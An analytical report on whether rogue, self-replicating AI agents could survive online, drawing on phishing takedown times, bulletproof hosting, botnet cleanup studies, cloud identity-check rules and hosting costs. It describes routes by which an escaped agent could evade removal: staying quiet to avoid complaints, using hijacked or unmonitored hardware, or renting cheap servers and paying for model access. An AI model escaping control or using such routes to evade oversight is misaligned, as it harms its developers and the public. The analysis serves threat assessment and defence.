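A complaint about a rogue AI agent would be most likely to stall when staff tried to understand it, because few abuse desks would have a procedure for a customer that was not a person. A complainant would probably get further by naming an offence the staff already knew, such as fraud or theft of the developer's software. Hosts removed phishing sites faster once they had dealt with a few, and the same may happen with agents, but the earliest agents would benefit from the hosts' inexperience.

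### Takedown times by type of site

Moore and Clayton asked whether the law, the criminals' technical tricks or the complainant's motivation most affected how long a site lasted. Their main figures are below. "Fast-flux" sites use a network of hijacked computers and keep changing which of them visitors reach, which makes the sites harder to remove.

| Type of site | Who was trying to remove it | Sites | Mean time online | Median time online |
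|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on free hosting, known to the company it imitated | The company | 240 | 4.3 hours | 0 hours |
| Phishing on free hosting, unknown to the company | Nobody in particular | 155 | 4.8 days | 29 hours |
| Phishing on fast-flux networks | Banks | 314 | 4 days | 26 hours |
| Fake escrow services | Volunteers | 696 | 9.3 days | 25 hours |
| Recruitment of money launderers | Volunteers, as a low priority | 67 | 12.8 days | 7.8 days |
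| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and police | 2,585 | 30 days | 12 days |
| Illegal pharmacies on fast-flux networks | Apparently nobody | 82 | 57 days | 59 days |

The fast-flux pharmacies and phishing sites provide the best test because they used the same technique, yet the pharmacies lasted 14 times as long. The pharmacies were illegal and their owners advertised them by spam, so many people must have known about them, but no bank was losing money to them.

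Banks showed a similar lack of interest in sites that recruited people to launder stolen money. These sites helped the criminals who robbed the banks, but each bank could hope that another would deal with the sites, and none did.

In October 2007, criminals running a laundering operation set up seven websites in the name of a real investment company, and all seven disappeared within 62 hours. Ten days after the first site appeared, a second operation used the same design under the name of a company that did not exist, and its sites lasted almost nine days on average. But impersonating a real company did not always lead to quick removal. Sites impersonating another investment company stayed online for 30 days on average. Impersonated companies usually just put a warning on their own websites.

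The study is observational, so the groups may differ in other ways. For example, phishing sites that a company failed to notice may have been less conspicuous to everyone else. The figures are from 2007 and 2008, and hosts may have improved since, although Virtualine's nine months of warnings show that very long delays still occur. The ranking is probably more reliable than the exact times.

The mean lifetimes are far above the medians because some sites last much longer than most. Half of the fake escrow sites were gone within about a day, but enough of the others lasted for weeks to pull the average above nine days. These long-lived sites matter more to an agent with twenty copies than to a fraudster with one website, because the agent needs only one copy to survive. Some sites stay online for years. In 2006 the Internet Watch Foundation found a site dating from 1999 that was still online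 after 20 separate reports to the authorities.

### Whether the findings carry over to AI agents

An agent that runs its own capable model needs far more computing power than a phishing page. Renting two H100 processors for thirty days would cost between $3,600 and $5,800 at the hourly price Palisade gave. That is 25 to 40 times what MaxiDed's customers typically paid for an abuse-tolerant physical server. MaxiDed took in about $38,000 a month on average, so an agent paying that rent would have been one of its most important customers.

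A host with such thin profits would have good reason to keep a customer like that, but it would also notice the customer. The merchants might have trouble finding the hardware, because they relied on hundreds of interchangeable suppliers and presumably fewer companies rent out powerful AI processors.

An agent that paid a company for access to a model would avoid these costs, since it would need only a cheap virtual server. But the bulletproof host could not protect the agent's account with the model provider, which would probably respond to abuse reports.

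Permissive hosts also attract attention. Police listened in on MaxiDed, Dutch police are following up on Virtualine's customers, and internet providers are building lists of such hosts' addresses. A noisy agent that expects complaints might accept that attention in exchange for a host that ignores them. A quiet agent would gain little, because it expects few complaints, and it might last longer with an ordinary host that doesn't watch its customers closely. Bulletproof hosting is therefore weaker support for the easier-world argument than it first appears, because it mostly helps agents that other people already have reasons to pursue.

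The findings on motivation apply better to a rogue agent. How quickly defenders removed it would depend heavily on whom it had harmed. If it stole from customers of a large bank, the bank would pursue it much as it pursues phishing sites. If it cheated scattered individuals, the response would be more like that to a fake escrow service, where volunteers do most of the removal. In the simple growth model, where copies double every five days, defenders have to remove each copy within about a week. Banks take a few hours, which would easily be fast enough, but volunteers take nine days on average, which would be too slow.

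The developer of a stolen or escaped model would have at least as strong a motive to pursue it as any bank, since the weights are among the developer's most valuable property. It might hesitate to tell outsiders, given how slowly AI companies disclosed the incidents of 2026, but contacting a host privately is easier than making a public announcement. An agent running on an open-weight model has no such owner pursuing it. The developer gave the model away and may not regard the agent as its problem.

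The comparison is least reassuring for an agent that harms no identifiable victim. Even the pharmacies had to advertise, and a phishing page has to be publicly visible to work, but an agent that does small jobs for satisfied customers may never prompt an abuse report. If nobody reports it, a host that handles reports in an hour would remove it no sooner than one that takes a month. Moore and Clayton's removal times also start when somebody first knew of a site, so they leave out most of the detection lag, which could be nearly all the time such an agent runs.

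A rogue agent would still have to pay rent on its server. In Noroozian and colleagues' records, 2,656 MaxiDed servers went offline early because of complaints, while 6,483 went offline because the lease ran out. Many of the customers whose leases ran out had presumably finished what they were doing, but an agent that couldn't pay would lose its server even if nobody complained.

Volunteers could make up for some of the missing complaints. Fake escrow sites initially took a very long time to remove, but their lifetimes fell as a volunteer group worked out efficient procedures and earned hosting companies' trust. The Swarmchasers might do the same for AI agents. But the escrow volunteers missed many sites. When Moore and Clayton searched the web for 81 unusual phrases that the fraudsters kept reusing, each search found about ten domains on average, and the volunteers had listed only two or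 three of them.

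## Which infections defenders clean up and which they leave

If an agent hijacks machines instead of renting them, its survival depends on the machines' owners, their internet providers and occasionally the police, rather than on a hosting company. These groups have dealt with botnets for more than twenty years, and researchers have measured how long some of the infections lasted.

### Conficker six years on

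The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just patched. In January 2009, a third of all machines still lacked the patch. Every day, each infected machine used a formula to generate 250 web addresses and tried to contact them, and the attackers needed to register only one of them to send new instructions.

The Conficker worm alarmed security specialists before it had done much harm. Early in 2009, Microsoft, domain registries, antivirus companies and academics formed the Conficker Working Group, which tried to register or block all the domain names before the attackers could use them. Small errors in March let the attackers update part of the botnet. In April they used it to sell fake antivirus software for $50 to $100 a copy, and close to a million people bought it. Police in several countries then put more effort into the case and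 in 2011 arrested several people connected with the $72 million scheme.

Conficker was therefore harmful in its first months. But the working group had cut most infected machines off from their operators, and the operators eventually abandoned them. The machines kept trying to contact addresses that defenders now controlled, which left a record of where the infections were. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used these records from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure how fast 62 countries got rid of the worm.

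Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. In the median country, the number fell by 37 percent a year, at which rate half of the infections would remain after about 18 months. The daily decline, about 0.13 percent, was roughly a fifth of the rate at which the riskiest servers rented through MaxiDed were taken down after complaints. These are net declines, so some machines may have been cleaned and then infected again.

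Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to help internet providers notify customers and clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found that these centres had no visible effect on how fast Conficker spread, how many machines it infected at its peak or how quickly it declined. Most of the infected machines were on the networks of consumer internet providers, which the centres were meant to help. People involved in the German and Dutch programmes said they had passed on the Conficker data. The providers may have done little with it because they saw a botnet without operators as a low risk.

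That decision would be understandable for a company that has to pay for the cleanup, but the machines were still vulnerable to other attacks. About 15 percent of the internet addresses in a newer and more dangerous botnet, GameoverZeus, also appeared in the Conficker records. The overlap was 6 percent when the researchers compared the two lists day by day, which reduces errors from reassigned addresses.

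Many owners also seem to have been hard to reach. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the versions of Windows it infected, so owners of infected machines were replacing or upgrading them more slowly than other people. Two North American internet providers that did notify customers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others soon caught the worm again. However, both providers had relatively few infections at the peak, and Finland, which has had a notification system since 2005, had kept its infection rates low for years.

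### Quarantining customers with Mirai

Mirai, which infects cameras, routers and other connected devices, is a better test of what an internet provider can achieve. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) worked with a European provider that had several million customers. From November 2017 to April 2018, they randomly assigned customers with infected devices to three groups. The provider quarantined the first group, whose members could reach only 41 websites and saw a page explaining how to remove the infection. It emailed the same advice to the second group and told the third group nothing for 14 days.

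The table also includes two groups that the researchers observed without random assignment.

| Customers | Number | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Emailed only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Not notified | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantined earlier, with a more technical message | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Business customers, not notified | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

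Quarantine clearly helped, although the groups were small. About three of the 40 quarantined customers still had an infection after two weeks, compared with about 11 of the 43 who received no warning. Email warnings made no measurable difference. Anthropic advises providers to warn the owners of infected devices and restrict their connections, and this trial supports the restrictions but not warnings sent by email.

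The cleanup rate was high even without any notification, partly because Mirai at that time existed only in a device's working memory, so switching the device off removed it. This doesn't explain why so few infections came back. Only five of the 97 customers in the earlier group had another infection over the next five months, whereas vulnerable devices in the researchers' laboratory caught Mirai again within minutes. Çetin and colleagues could not account for the difference. They expected cleanup rates to fall as malware became able to survive a restart, and an AI agent with that ability would also lose fewer devices to chance restarts.

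If cleanup had proceeded at a steady pace over the two weeks, the removal rate would have been about 18 percent a day with quarantine and 10 percent without it. In the simple growth model, copies that double every five days when nobody interferes grow at about 14 percent a day. Such a population would therefore shrink if providers quarantined every affected customer, and would keep growing if they did nothing.

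This provider could not have quarantined every affected customer, because it did not know who all of them were. It relied on daily reports from the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks compromised machines, and these listed only about a tenth of the infected addresses the researchers could see. If the provider quarantined only that tenth, the average removal rate would be between 10 and 11 percent a day, and the population would still double about every three weeks.

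Even these reports depended on Mirai devices constantly scanning the internet for others to infect, in a recognisable pattern. An AI agent that had stopped spreading, or had never started, would not reveal itself this way.

Cost is another obstacle. About half of the quarantined customers phoned the provider's help desk, compared with 3 of the 40 who got only an email. Some customers ran small businesses over home connections and lost money while they were offline, and a few threatened to cancel their contracts. The provider pays for the support calls and risks losing customers, but quarantine mainly benefits strangers whom the infected devices would have attacked. Only a fraction of internet providers had a quarantine system when the study appeared.

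### Takedowns and what grows back

Police and security companies often go after a botnet's operators and servers instead of cleaning each device. In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled the infrastructure of four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which together had compromised more than three million devices. According to Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026), Aisuru appeared in late 2024 and by mid-2025 was launching record-breaking DDoS attacks, which flood a website or network with so much traffic that it stops working.

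The four botnets had launched hundreds of thousands of attacks, often to extort money from victims. Some hit internet addresses belonging to the US Department of Defense, whose investigators carried out the American seizures with help from nearly two dozen technology companies. Although such attacks seem very likely to provoke a response, the seizures came about nine months after the first record-breaking attacks.

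Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found that a new version of Kimwolf had been active since February, a month before the seizures, CyberScoop reports. Its makers had designed it to be harder for police to disrupt. Clubic's *Boîtiers Android TV : Kimwolf renaît avec une méthode d'attaque inédite* concludes that the authorities struck infrastructure that the operators were already abandoning. However, the researchers could not tell whether the new version came from the original operators or from another group using the name.

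It is less clear how much of Kimwolf grew back. Clubic's figure of 1.8 million infected devices dates from the end of 2025, before the seizures. In June, the DDoS protection company StormWall claimed that the takedown had not improved the situation with DDoS attacks in Russia, according to CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026). StormWall has a commercial interest in the threat, and other botnets could have launched the attacks. Krebs on Security had noted in March that several newer botnets were copying Kimwolf's way of spreading and competing for the same devices.

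Researchers have better measurements of Mozi, a botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices. In late 2023 somebody, perhaps its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that shut down the malware on infected devices. Many people described this as a complete takedown, but *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) counted an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025. Earlier studies had found about 17,000 in 2022 and between 10,000 and 20,000 in 2019. The newest flaw the malware exploited dated from 2022, and the researchers saw no new versions or instructions, so apparently no one was maintaining the botnet.

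Half of the Mozi botnet's infections were gone within about 10 hours, and the average infection lasted about two days. The botnet survived because it infected new devices as fast as it lost old ones, and because a few infections lasted throughout the measurements. At one Pakistani internet provider, the number of infected addresses rose from 4 to 1,014, probably because someone connected old, vulnerable equipment.

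An AI agent would struggle to match this pace. On Anthropic's television boxes, the larger of the two small models would need about three days or more to prepare one new device. If its copies lasted only as long as Mozi infections, most would disappear before finishing a successor. The smaller model would need roughly one to two days, so its copies would do little more than replace themselves. An agent that could survive a restart or had faster machines would have a better chance. A botnet of ordinary malware can survive high turnover because its program is tiny, but an agent carrying its own model would need to keep each device for longer.

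### Why some botnets last for decades

The Sality botnet began in 2003 and lasted until 31 August 2026. It stole cryptocurrency and spread other malware, and at its peak its operator had access to as many as a million machines, according to Europol figures in CircleID. The figure of 11 million in news reports is the number of internet addresses connected with Sality over its whole life. *Peer Pressure*, an account by CrowdStrike, a security company that took part in the takedown, puts the number of infected machines the operator could still reach at just over 15,000.

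*Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) attributes Sality's survival to its design. Infected machines passed instructions to one another, so there was no central server to seize. Europol traces the police work back to 2017, 14 years after Sality began, and neglect may explain some of those years. The U.S. Department of Justice says that owners were typically unaware of the infection, so most would have had no reason to complain.

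Sality shrank from as many as a million machines to about 15,000 before the takedown. Presumably many owners replaced their computers or installed better protection without knowing about Sality. An agent running on neglected machines would lose them in a similar way, so it would have to keep finding new ones even if nobody pursued it.

Police sometimes pursue much smaller networks when the damage is greater. In November 2026, US authorities announced that they had removed Gootloader, malware they blamed for ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, from more than 100 servers. They also seized web domains used in related crimes (Phillips, 2026, *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*). A hundred servers is far fewer than a million Conficker infections, but ransomware victims can lose their data and have to stop work, so they have strong reason to call the police.

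Police arrested people over Conficker's fake antivirus software two years after it was sold, and Clubic reports that the alleged mastermind of Kimwolf was arrested in Canada in May 2026. Officials did not name anyone behind Sality. These cases don't show what share of cybercrime complaints lead to an arrest, because police announce successful operations much more often than they announce complaints they set aside.

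A low arrest rate would matter less for a rogue agent than for a criminal gang. Arresting Kimwolf's operators might stop them from building another botnet, but an agent without an operator has nobody whose arrest would stop it. Police might also be less interested in such an agent, because they usually want a suspect they can prosecute. They could pursue somebody who released the agent deliberately, but if it escaped by accident, there might be nobody to prosecute.

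### Whether rogue AI would get more attention

Defenders might neglect a rogue AI agent because their effort tends to follow losses, as the responses to Kimwolf, Gootloader and the abandoned Conficker machines suggest. A quiet agent on someone's spare server would slightly raise the owner's electricity bill and cause most other people no loss. Even if the server's address appeared on a list of suspicious ones, the provider would have to decide whether to risk annoying a paying customer by acting on it.

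The contrary view is that people would find even a harmless rogue agent far more alarming than a botnet. Botnets are familiar, and most do the same few things. An AI system that nobody controls might learn new skills or move to more important targets, so governments and AI companies would have reason to pursue it before it caused losses. Volunteers were already searching the web for stray agents by the autumn of 2026, although most of those agents had done little damage. The agents on DseWiki received international news coverage, which ordinary spam on a nearly abandoned wiki would not get.

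Conficker partly supports this view. The working group formed because of what the botnet might do, and Microsoft offered a $250,000 reward for information about who wrote it. So defenders can mount a large response to a possible future danger, and the first confirmed rogue AI agent would very likely provoke one.

But the working group succeeded only in cutting off the operators. In 2010 it called the failure to clean infected machines its biggest shortcoming. This was tolerable with Conficker because an infected machine does little without instructions. An AI agent that runs its own model needs no instructions, so any copy left behind could continue to act. Cleaning infected machines would therefore be the most important part of the work against this kind of agent.

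Michael Bailey expects most devices to take instructions only from the few machines that run the model. If he is right, the difference is smaller, because switching those machines off would leave the rest as inert as the Conficker infections.

Most of the attention in 2026 has also gone to agents that belonged to large AI companies. Journalists could ask OpenAI for an explanation, and regulators could ask when it had found out. An agent with no identifiable owner might be more frightening, but there would be nobody to question, and after the first reports there might be little to report until it did something.

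### If incidents become common

The first rogue agent would be an international story, but the five-hundredth might only be recorded in a database, particularly if the previous ones had done little except use other people's computers. The Mozi botnet once produced a very large share of the malicious traffic from connected devices and attracted a lot of attention from researchers and the press. Two years after its supposed takedown, it was still infecting thousands of devices a day, and few people outside the field noticed.

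Triage makes defenders even less likely to deal with small cases. Suppose defenders can trace and remove ten agents a week and always deal with the most harmful first. If eight harmful agents and four quiet ones appear every week, defenders have time for two of the quiet ones. If the number of harmful agents rises to ten, defenders have no time for the quiet ones, which all survive even though they are no better at hiding.

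Defenders could hire more people as cases grew, and losses would give them a reason to. But companies and police forces would probably base their budgets on the damage agents caused, so agents that had not yet hurt anyone would still be their lowest priority. Someone would have to pay specifically to search for those agents.

A few organisations keep working after public interest has faded. Investigators worked on Sality for nine years, and Shadowserver then helped internet providers find the remaining infected devices. Asghari and colleagues recommended long-term funding for the servers that record infected machines' attempts to make contact, because cleanup takes years. Similar funding for groups that track AI agents could continue after a surge of press coverage ends. Volunteers who search in their spare time are more likely to stop when the finds become routine, though the groups that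 fought fake escrow sites became more efficient with practice.

### Whether automation makes small cases cheap

Automated defence could make triage less important. If finding and removing an agent cost a few cents, defenders would have little reason to ignore quiet ones. Some defences already cost about that little. Asghari and colleagues regard automatic updates and unattended cleanup as some of the strongest tools against botnets, partly because countries with more pirated software had much higher infection rates. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turned updates off, fearing that an update would disable their copy. Conficker also turned off Windows updates, so automatic repair worked worst on machines that were already infected.

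AI could help with the steps that still take human time. Within hours of the DseWiki report, one volunteer's AI agent found more sites with traces of OpenAI's agents. An AI assistant could also take many of the help-desk calls that made quarantine expensive. About a third of the quarantined customers in the Mirai study said they had run a virus scanner on their computer, which could not clean an infected camera. An assistant could have told them which device to disconnect.

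However, cheap automated responses do not always work. Emails cost almost nothing to send, but they had no measurable effect on Mirai. Quarantine worked because it interrupted the customer's internet service, and better software would not spare customers that disruption. Automatic quarantine would also cut off some customers by mistake. If a detector wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of customers each month, a provider with three million customers would wrongly cut off about 3,000 of them each month, even though its network might contain only a few dozen rogue agents or none.

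A quiet agent is also the hardest for an automated detector to recognise. Mirai's scans looked the same on every infected device, but an AI agent could browse websites and run ordinary software, as millions of authorised agents do. Detectors would have to distinguish an agent that nobody is responsible for from one whose owner is not paying attention, which may require asking the owner.

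## Computing power available without identity checks or monitoring

A provider needs to know who its customer is to find out who is responsible for a suspicious agent. Some providers check customers' identities before renting them a machine, while others ask for little more than a means of payment. Many of the world's processors are not run by a provider at all. Powerful hardware is usually easier to monitor than weak hardware, so an agent that avoids identity checks will often have to run a less capable model.

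### Who can see what a machine is doing

| Where the processors are | Identity check | Who might notice an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Large clouds | Account and payment details, sometimes more | The cloud company, from the machines rented, the hours and the volume of traffic |
| Smaller rental firms and resellers | Varies, and the hardware's owner may know only the reseller | The same signs, but split between two or more companies |
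| Peer-to-peer markets, where owners rent processors to strangers | Often just an account and a payment | The machine's owner, from its load, and whoever runs the market |
| Privately owned graphics cards | None | The owner |
| Hijacked devices | None | The owner, if the device slows down, or the internet provider, from its traffic |

Only the last two rows are strictly unmonitored. A cloud company always has some record of a customer, if only for billing, but it doesn't normally inspect the customer's programs, and sometimes it can't. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cryptocurrency technology and AI might be combined, describes sealed-off areas of a processor that can conceal a program, its input and its output. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this secrecy, so a cloud company can't treat it as a sign of trouble.

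Resellers such as MaxiDed make it harder to trace a customer, but in late 2026 chip suppliers reportedly started asking who was renting their hardware. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that Nvidia wants to see the customer lists of neoclouds (companies that buy its processors and rent them out) before it allocates them any chips. Nvidia declined to comment. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) says that some sellers of Nvidia chips have also reportedly refused to supply neoclouds that rent any capacity to Chinese firms. These suppliers are looking for Chinese companies, and a list of names would help them find a rogue agent only if somebody already suspected one of the customers.

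Peer-to-peer markets may suit a rogue agent, particularly if they accept cryptocurrency, which people can hold and transfer without identifying themselves. Allen and colleagues warn that combining AI agents with decentralised systems could create "unstoppable autonomous agents", though they leave open which such threats are realistic. They also report that mainstream AI has not yet really adopted decentralised infrastructure, and that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralised only in name. If a company still runs the market, it may be able to remove an agent from it.

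The computing power in each class is hard to estimate because public figures tend to count data centres by size or owner, not by how well the owner knows its customers. METR thought in 2024 that many suitable processors were outside the large clouds. Faisal says demand for neoclouds' chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, while Mondaq's *算力中心的MaaS服务合规进阶*, a legal guide to Chinese computing centres, mentions idle capacity at some of them. Hijacked household devices add very little, since Anthropic estimates that two million of them provide only about as much computing power as 40 H100s.

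The total amount of unmonitored computing power matters little for survival, because a single agent needs at most a couple of servers, but it matters more for growth. A thousand copies, each with its own server of eight H100s, would need 8,000 of these processors, and renting that many without anyone asking questions would be difficult.

### Customer-identification rules in December 2026

No US rule in force in December 2026 seems to require cloud companies to verify the identity of all their customers. The closest attempt was in January 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed requiring US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to check the identity of foreign customers. The order behind the proposal, as summarised in the text on Justia (2024), called for checks on both new and existing account holders.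 Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* points out that the definition of a cloud service was broad, covering any service on which customers can run software they choose.

These checks would have applied to rentals of any size, which makes them more relevant to a rogue agent than most later rules. Their main gap was that they applied only to foreigners. An agent has no nationality, so their effect on it would have depended on what identity it gave and how carefully the provider examined that identity.

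BIS appears to have neither finalized nor formally withdrawn the proposal. The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no later step. AGORA, a database of AI laws, also describes the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy of the proposal from March 2025.

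The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to requiring identity checks, telling the government that they were costly, burdensome for small companies and ineffective against large-scale abuse of cloud services. It wanted the government to encourage better detection of abuse instead. The Chamber represents companies that would have had to pay for the checks, but its point about effectiveness is reasonable when applied to criminals, who can use stolen or borrowed identities. For now, checks may work better against AI agents, which in early 2026 still couldn't pass them reliably without human help.

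BIS addressed rented computing power again in November 2026, with a rule aimed mainly at Chinese companies. It had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A company that could not import advanced chips could therefore still rent them in another country. BIS (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the restrictions in this way.

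The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in certain countries or whose ultimate parent is based there. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that these countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

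National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the rule, BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone from the listed countries directly or indirectly owns a customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the matter before going ahead.

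Checks on who owns a customer could make things harder for a rogue agent by accident, because an agent posing as a company might have to name its owner. But a data centre checking for Chinese or Russian parent companies has no particular reason to ask whether any person is in charge of the software its customer runs, so a customer with a plausible owner in a permitted country would pass.

The rule also might not last. WilmerHale notes that it is unclear whether BIS has the legal authority to impose all of it. BIS had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over remote access to chips. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS decide which items and uses to control, so BIS could in principle write rules for much smaller rentals. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026,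 but it was still stuck in the Senate in late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. On 4 December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill, but the Remote Access Security Act was not among them.

Two narrower American measures also focus on foreign rivals. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires companies in China that buy certain licensed chips to screen their users, to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) says that the Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Reporting a suspected rogue agent with no link to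 a foreign government would fall outside the bill's main purpose.

According to Mondaq, companies that rent out computing power in China need a telecommunications licence, but some operate without one, describing their service as a test or pilot and applying later. Licensing lets the authorities identify who sells computing power, but not who uses it. China also has real-name rules for many internet services, which may cover some of these customers. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 places duties on developers of powerful models and on companies that use AI in sensitive areas, but it does not require cloud companies to identify the people who rent their processors.

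### Why size thresholds miss a running agent

Many AI rules apply only above a certain amount of computing power, because regulators want to find the few organisations able to train the most capable models. The 2024 proposal included a reporting duty of this kind alongside its identity checks. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, US cloud companies would have had to report any foreign customer's transaction that could result in the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. Running a model somebody else had already trained would not have triggered this duty.

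The difference in scale is enormous. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text, and running it takes about two per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Suppose a developer trained a model with 27 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training would take

$$6 \times (27 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.4 \times 10^{24}$$

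operations. An agent that used this model to process 10 million tokens a day would need, over thirty days,

$$2 \times (27 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.6 \times 10^{19}$$

operations, or about 150,000 times fewer. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The agent would have to run for about 50,000 years to use that much.

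The November rule counts all the computing power that a data centre provides to the companies it covers, whether for training or anything else. The threshold is 12 million units of a BIS performance measure, or about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA. WilmerHale considers this notably low for the companies the rule is meant to catch. An agent renting eight H100s would reach about 1 percent of the threshold, and that computing power would count only if someone linked the agent to a company from a listed country.

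Thresholds low enough to cover such an agent would also cover a vast number of ordinary customers, since universities, start-ups and hobbyists all rent one to eight processors. At that scale, regulators would learn more by asking who the customer is than by measuring how much computing power the customer uses.

### What it costs to run an open-weight model

Some sceptics argue that rogue agents will struggle to pay for hosting even if nobody looks for them. The best open-weight models are very large, and few people manage to run them at home. The replication experiments used both small and large models, which makes it possible to estimate an agent's hosting costs.

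The memory a model needs, in gigabytes, is roughly

$$M = \frac{N \times b}{8} \times 1.2,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions and $b$ is the number of bits used to store each one. The factor of 1.2 is a rough allowance for the text the model is working on. Developers often train models at 16 bits per parameter, and users compress them to 8 or 4 bits to save memory, at some cost in quality.

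The rents in the table below are based on the price Palisade gave in May 2026, $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the table assumes that an agent needing more than one H100 has to rent whole servers of eight.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Memory needed | H100s rented | Rent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 65 GB | 1 | $1,800–$2,900 |
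| GLM-5.2 (744 billion parameters) | 4 | 446 GB | 8 | $14,400–$23,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | 8 | 893 GB | 16 | $28,800–$46,100 |

The agent that reportedly earned $200 a week from blog posts would make about $860 in thirty days. Over the same period, running even the small model on one H100 would cost two to three times that income, and running the compressed version of the large model would cost 17 to 27 times. On these figures, the sceptics are right about a single agent that earns its money honestly, rents its hardware and runs a top open-weight model.

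The small model is much closer to breaking even. At Palisade's prices, $200 a week would rent one H100 for 50 to 80 hours, so an agent that could earn the same money in less time might get by without running constantly. It might also use cheaper hardware, because Qwen3.6-27B compressed to 4 bits needs about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming card. The agent could rent that card all month if the price was below about $1.19 an hour. It would pay nothing to use a card it had taken over in somebody's home, which is also the hardware that outsiders are least able to monitor.

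Several copies could also share a large model, since one server can answer many requests at once. If each copy earned $860 a month, 17 to 27 of them could together pay for the compressed GLM-5.2. They probably wouldn't all earn that much, because the market for automatically written blog posts is limited. The host could also stop every copy by switching off the shared server.

Crime could pay for far more computing power. Fraud on the scale METR considered would bring in many times the $23,000 monthly rent, but it would also give banks a reason to pursue the agent.

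Competition is a more serious problem for the honest agent than rent. It would compete with companies that use better models and run them more cheaply, because they share large data centres among millions of customers. As more companies automate a task, its price should fall towards the most efficient company's costs, which may be lower than those of a lone agent on a rented server. A model that would have made its only owner rich ten years ago might earn almost nothing today. Cheaper and better open-weight models wouldn't solve this, because the agent's competitors could use them too.

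The competition argument seems a sound explanation of why rogue agents probably won't become rich, but it is a weaker reason to think none could survive. An agent only needs to cover its costs, not make a profit for shareholders. If it steals computing power instead of buying it, the price it can charge for its work hardly matters.

### An agent that pays for someone else's model

An agent can avoid most of these costs by paying a company for access to a model. OpenClaw, an open-source program that became popular in early 2026, can run agents this way. These agents consist mainly of a few text files containing their instructions, personality and memory. AI safety researchers discussing this threat have estimated that the files unique to one such agent total about 50 kilobytes. The compressed weights of GLM-5.2 are about seven million times larger.

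To replicate, an agent that doesn't carry its own weights needs to copy its files to another server, install the freely available program and start it. Current models can do this. The researchers therefore expect such agents to spread out of control before agents that carry their own weights do. They also expect natural selection among the copies, since each can rewrite its instructions or combine them with another agent's.

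The costs are low too. Running a commercial model continuously for thirty days would cost about $720 at a dollar an hour, the approximate rate one maker reported for some configurations. An ordinary virtual server through MaxiDed cost about $25 a month. The total, about $745, is slightly less than the $860 the blogging agent would earn. These figures come from different systems and years, so they show only that the costs and earnings are of similar size. Still, they suggest that hosting costs alone can't rule out this kind of agent.

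This design exposes the agent to the model provider, because the agent has to send the provider everything the model will work on, usually including the agent's instructions and part of its memory. A hosting company may see only a small server making many requests to an AI company, as many legitimate businesses' servers do, but the model provider can read the requests if its privacy rules allow. If copies of the agent share the same instructions, a provider that has recognised one can search for the others and close all their accounts within minutes.

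In practice, the provider has to notice the first rogue agent among millions of authorised agents that also run for long periods, keep notes and write to other computers. OpenAI took weeks to find even the message board on its own systems. A banned agent could also move to another provider, including the many companies that sell access to open-weight models. It would then need a new account and a way to pay, and each gives another company a chance to refuse it.

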